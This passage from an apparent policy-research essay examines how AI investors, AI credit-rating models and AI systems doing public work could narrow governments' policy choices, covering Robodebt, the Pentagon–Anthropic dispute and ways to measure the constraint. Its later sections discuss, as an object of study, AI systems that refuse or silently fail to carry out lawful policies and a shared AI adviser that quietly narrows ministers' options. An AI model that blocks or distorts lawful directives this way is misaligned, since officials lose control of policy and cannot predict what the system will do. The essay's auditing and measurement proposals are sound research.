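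Other evidence suggests that AI investors distinguish between policies. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund study, examined share prices around the European Union's proposal for an AI law in April 2021. Firms with a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns. If investors had seen the law simply as a cost, those firms should have done worse. Perhaps investors expected the rules to favour firms already well placed to comply. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorted news about AI risk into four types and found clear differences in how the market priced them.

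Calls for restraint have affected share prices less than votes have. When AI executives called for slower development in September 2026, the Nasdaq index fell by 147 points, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. That is well under 1%, compared with a fall of more than 5% on 5 November. Investors may have thought a voluntary slowdown unlikely.

These investors can reason as bond investors do and still watch different policies. A fund that lends to 20 governments can ignore a planning rule in one country, but a lender to a single data-centre company can't. The rule's effect on that lender is also clear, because fewer data centres mean less income to repay the debt. By contrast, the three-equation model of the economy doesn't settle whether a new labour law is good or bad for a government bond. The price of insurance against default by CoreWeave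 reached a record on 5 November, which fits the earlier finding that lenders look at more policies once they take default seriously.

So the constraint may be narrow but apply to different policies. AI investors seem to care about policies that affect how fast and how cheaply companies can build, such as planning, electricity, water and AI regulation. That list is longer than inflation and the deficit, and it includes decisions that voters notice, like whether a power line crosses their town. None of this evidence suggests that AI investors care about pensions or dismissal law.

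AI companies can't leave a country as quickly as bond investors can. Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, said after the election that every hyperscaler, meaning the largest cloud computing companies, was asking "Do we need to build outside the United States?" She has an obvious interest in governments believing that companies might build elsewhere. Existing data centres are hard to move. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion. An owner could in principle ship the chips abroad, but not the property and power infrastructure, which account for about $2.7 billion of that cost. Companies can therefore threaten mainly to build future data centres elsewhere, and that threat would weaken when the boom ended.

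These companies are far fewer than bondholders. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to exceed $800 billion in 2026. If the five spent equal amounts and one halved its spending, the total would fall by a tenth. No bondholder of ordinary size has that much influence, so Mosley's argument depends on many managers following the same figures. Five companies can have an effect without a shared test like the 3% deficit limit. They can also bargain directly with ministers and ask for things that would never appear on a list of indicators.

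That could change as outside investors finance more of the construction. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five companies' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, and describes a shift towards leases, private credit and other outside finance. Lenders who finance many projects might develop shared criteria of their own. Their horizon may be similar to that of bond managers, who look one to three years ahead. The capacity that UBS thought was at risk in November was due in 2028.

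### AI systems that assess governments for investors

Investors could also use AI to study governments. In the invented example from the interviews section, a fund had $50 million in each of 20 countries. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year, studying one country's labour law pays only if it raises the return on that country's bonds by 0.2 percentage points. If a language model can do the same reading for $100, the gain needed falls to 0.0002 points. Under Mosley's argument about the cost of information, investors would then look at many more policies.

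The three-equation argument predicts much less change. Even after an AI model has processed every clause of a law on dismissal, its prediction of whether firms will hire first or invest first is still a guess, because the text of the law doesn't contain the answer. Making laws easier to analyze also doesn't lengthen managers' horizons or loosen their ties to an index.

The two arguments differ most over rich democracies. In countries that might default, investors already have reason to pay for research into politics and policy, so cheaper research would mostly let smaller funds do what larger ones do now. In rich democracies, cheaper research could lead investors to examine policies they have so far ignored, but the effect on yields would probably be small because default there is so unlikely.

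Little research seems to have been published on language models that rate governments' creditworthiness. The nearest work uses older kinds of machine reading. *Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Sovereign Risk* (2025) compares daily CDS prices for 42 economies with indicators drawn from a database that monitors news in more than 100 languages. By contrast, Breen and colleagues needed thousands of hand-coded newspaper paragraphs to track political news about one country. Collecting political information now takes less work, but this doesn't show that investors charge governments for a wider range of policies.

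*Predicting Credit Spreads and Ratings with Machine Learning* (2025) uses machine learning to assess bond risk from non-financial data as well as accounts. It criticises human rating analysts for being too generous in booms and overreacting in slumps. A model might avoid these errors, or it might reproduce them if it is trained on the analysts' past ratings. It might also reproduce the agencies' penalty for generous unemployment insurance, whether or not that penalty is justified.

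The number of AI suppliers matters because fund managers watch the indicators their rivals watch. If most funds relied on the same two or three models, any policy that lowered a government's score in those models would become a shared test, much as the 3% deficit limit did. The constraint could then be broad as well as strong, even if investors had no views of their own on policies such as pensions. If funds used many models that disagreed, their trades would largely cancel out. In either case, investors could sell as quickly as they do now, and governments would probably learn to write budgets that score well in the models.

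### AI systems that carry out public work

Software that decides benefit claims one person at a time can harm many people without noticeably changing the totals that bond investors react to. Suppose an agency pays $5,000 a year to each of a million people, and a new AI system wrongly refuses 1% of them. Ten thousand people would lose their benefit, but spending would fall by only $50 million out of $5 billion, which nobody watching the deficit would notice.

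Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, caused this kind of harm with software far simpler than today's AI. It averaged people's annual income from tax records evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and was then unemployed for six months appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, even while on benefits. The government then demanded repayment. It later conceded that debts calculated this way had no proper legal basis, and refunded hundreds of thousands of people. Officials had adopted the method to save money, so no supplier forced it on them. But the scheme shows that a rule inside a system can change what people receive while the law on benefits stays the same.

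*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which such a system damages democracy more widely. In it, citizens lose the ability to argue with the state about who deserves support, officials defend their procedures, and people give up or resist. Robodebt shows that the scenario's first steps are plausible.

Suppliers can also refuse to let a government use their systems in certain ways. The clearest case so far is the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts it from the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded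 that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Courts have since disagreed about what the government may do. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, and blocked a government-wide ban. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) emphasises that the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the prospect that a heavily restricted model might stop working during a military operation. Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.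 It has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Anthropic's constraint on the Pentagon was narrow, covering only two uses, but it was absolute within them. A government can keep a policy that bondholders dislike by paying more to borrow, but the Pentagon could not buy the two prohibited uses from Anthropic at any price. The possibility of buying from another supplier limited the constraint. If every capable supplier had prohibited the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to give them up or build its own system.

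The dispute also shows that the government has leverage over its supplier. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Culpepper's idea of mutual dependence fits this better than the idea that the state simply obeys whoever it relies on. A smaller government, with less to spend and no power over the supplier's other customers, would have less leverage.

A government could find it harder to stop using an AI system the longer it relies on it. The Pentagon was removing a fairly new product, and the 180 days were a deadline, so we can't infer from them how long a replacement took. An agency that has run its benefits on one system for ten years may no longer employ anyone who can do the work by hand. A system that won't carry out a new policy also stops it on the first day, whereas bond investors' reaction affects the budget gradually, as debt falls due over years.

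Kulveit and colleagues also worry about AI writing laws and advising on them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that well-aligned systems, meaning ones that reliably pursue what people want, could do this better than humans, and that citizens could have AI systems to represent them. But if most governments used the same AI adviser, even a well-aligned one could narrow the choices ministers see. That would be the broadest constraint, because it could affect any policy, and the hardest to detect, because ministers would never propose what the adviser left out.

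### How to measure breadth

Researchers could adapt the methods they have used on bond markets, provided they keep the number of policies that matter separate from how much each one matters. One way is to estimate the effect of each policy, ignore its sign, and calculate

breadth = (sum of the effects)² ÷ sum of the squared effects.

The table applies this to five policies with invented effects on the return investors demand, in percentage points.

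| Effects of the five policies | Breadth |
|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.05, 0.05, 0, 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 5 |

The first two rows differ tenfold in strength but have the same breadth. For Mosley's eight measures of taxing and spending, the formula gives a breadth of 3.7 when the unreliable effects are set to zero. That is probably too high, because government size and tax revenue measure much the same thing. Random error also raises the figure by making policies with no effect appear to have small ones. Researchers would have to choose the list of policies in advance and check what score chance alone produces.

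A survey could start as Mosley's interviews did, by asking AI investors what they look at. It should then ask every investor about the same list of policies, so that researchers don't have to guess why someone left a policy out. Investors could also choose between pairs of invented countries that differ in their deficits, planning rules, electricity prices, pensions and labour law. The constraint would count as narrow if only the policies that affect building and running data centres changed their choices. The survey should instead ask officials who buy AI systems which lawful plans they changed or dropped because a supplier or a system would not carry them out. Their answers would identify some of the policies that are missing from price data because of selection.

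For the regression, the yield could give way to the return investors demand from AI companies, or to the amount those companies invest in each country:

AI investment = country baseline + year baseline + effects of each policy + other influences.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* measures how strongly each company's share price responds to each type of news, then tests whether investors earn higher returns for holding the more sensitive shares. Applying the same method to news about planning, tax, labour and pensions, instead of the four AI risks, would show which policies carry a premium. To show that the constraint is narrow, the estimates for pensions and labour law would need to be both precise and close to zero. The study of 47 reforms could not show this because its estimates were too imprecise to detect an effect.

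An event study could compare AI companies with others on the days when governments announce or voters decide something:

reaction = abnormal return of AI companies − abnormal return of other companies.

Close votes would be especially useful, because investors can't anticipate the result. Researchers should record trading as well as prices. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) did so around an event in February 2026 that made AI look like a threat to some technology service firms. Trading roughly doubled in both those firms and the comparison group, but prices fell sharply mainly in the firms under threat. Investors can evidently pay attention to news without pushing prices down much. Short windows will miss part of the reaction, though. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares sensitive to AI news earned extra returns around the release of new models,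 but much of the gain built up gradually between releases.

AI systems that assess governments allow a cleaner experiment than human investors do. A researcher can give a model a complete file on a country, change one policy, and ask for a new rating or yield. Repeating this for 50 policies and several models would also help distinguish between the two explanations for the narrow constraint. If the cost of information is the only obstacle, the models should mostly agree on how a labour reform affects yields. Agreement would not be conclusive, however, because models trained on the same texts may share mistakes.

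Auditors could test an AI system that carries out public work by instructing it to apply each of a range of lawful policies to the same set of cases, then counting how many policies it fails to carry out correctly. If it failed only on a few uses that the supplier had openly prohibited, the constraint would be narrow and the government could plan around it. Scattered failures across benefits, tax and policing would be more worrying, even if each was rare, because ministers could not predict which policies the system would change.
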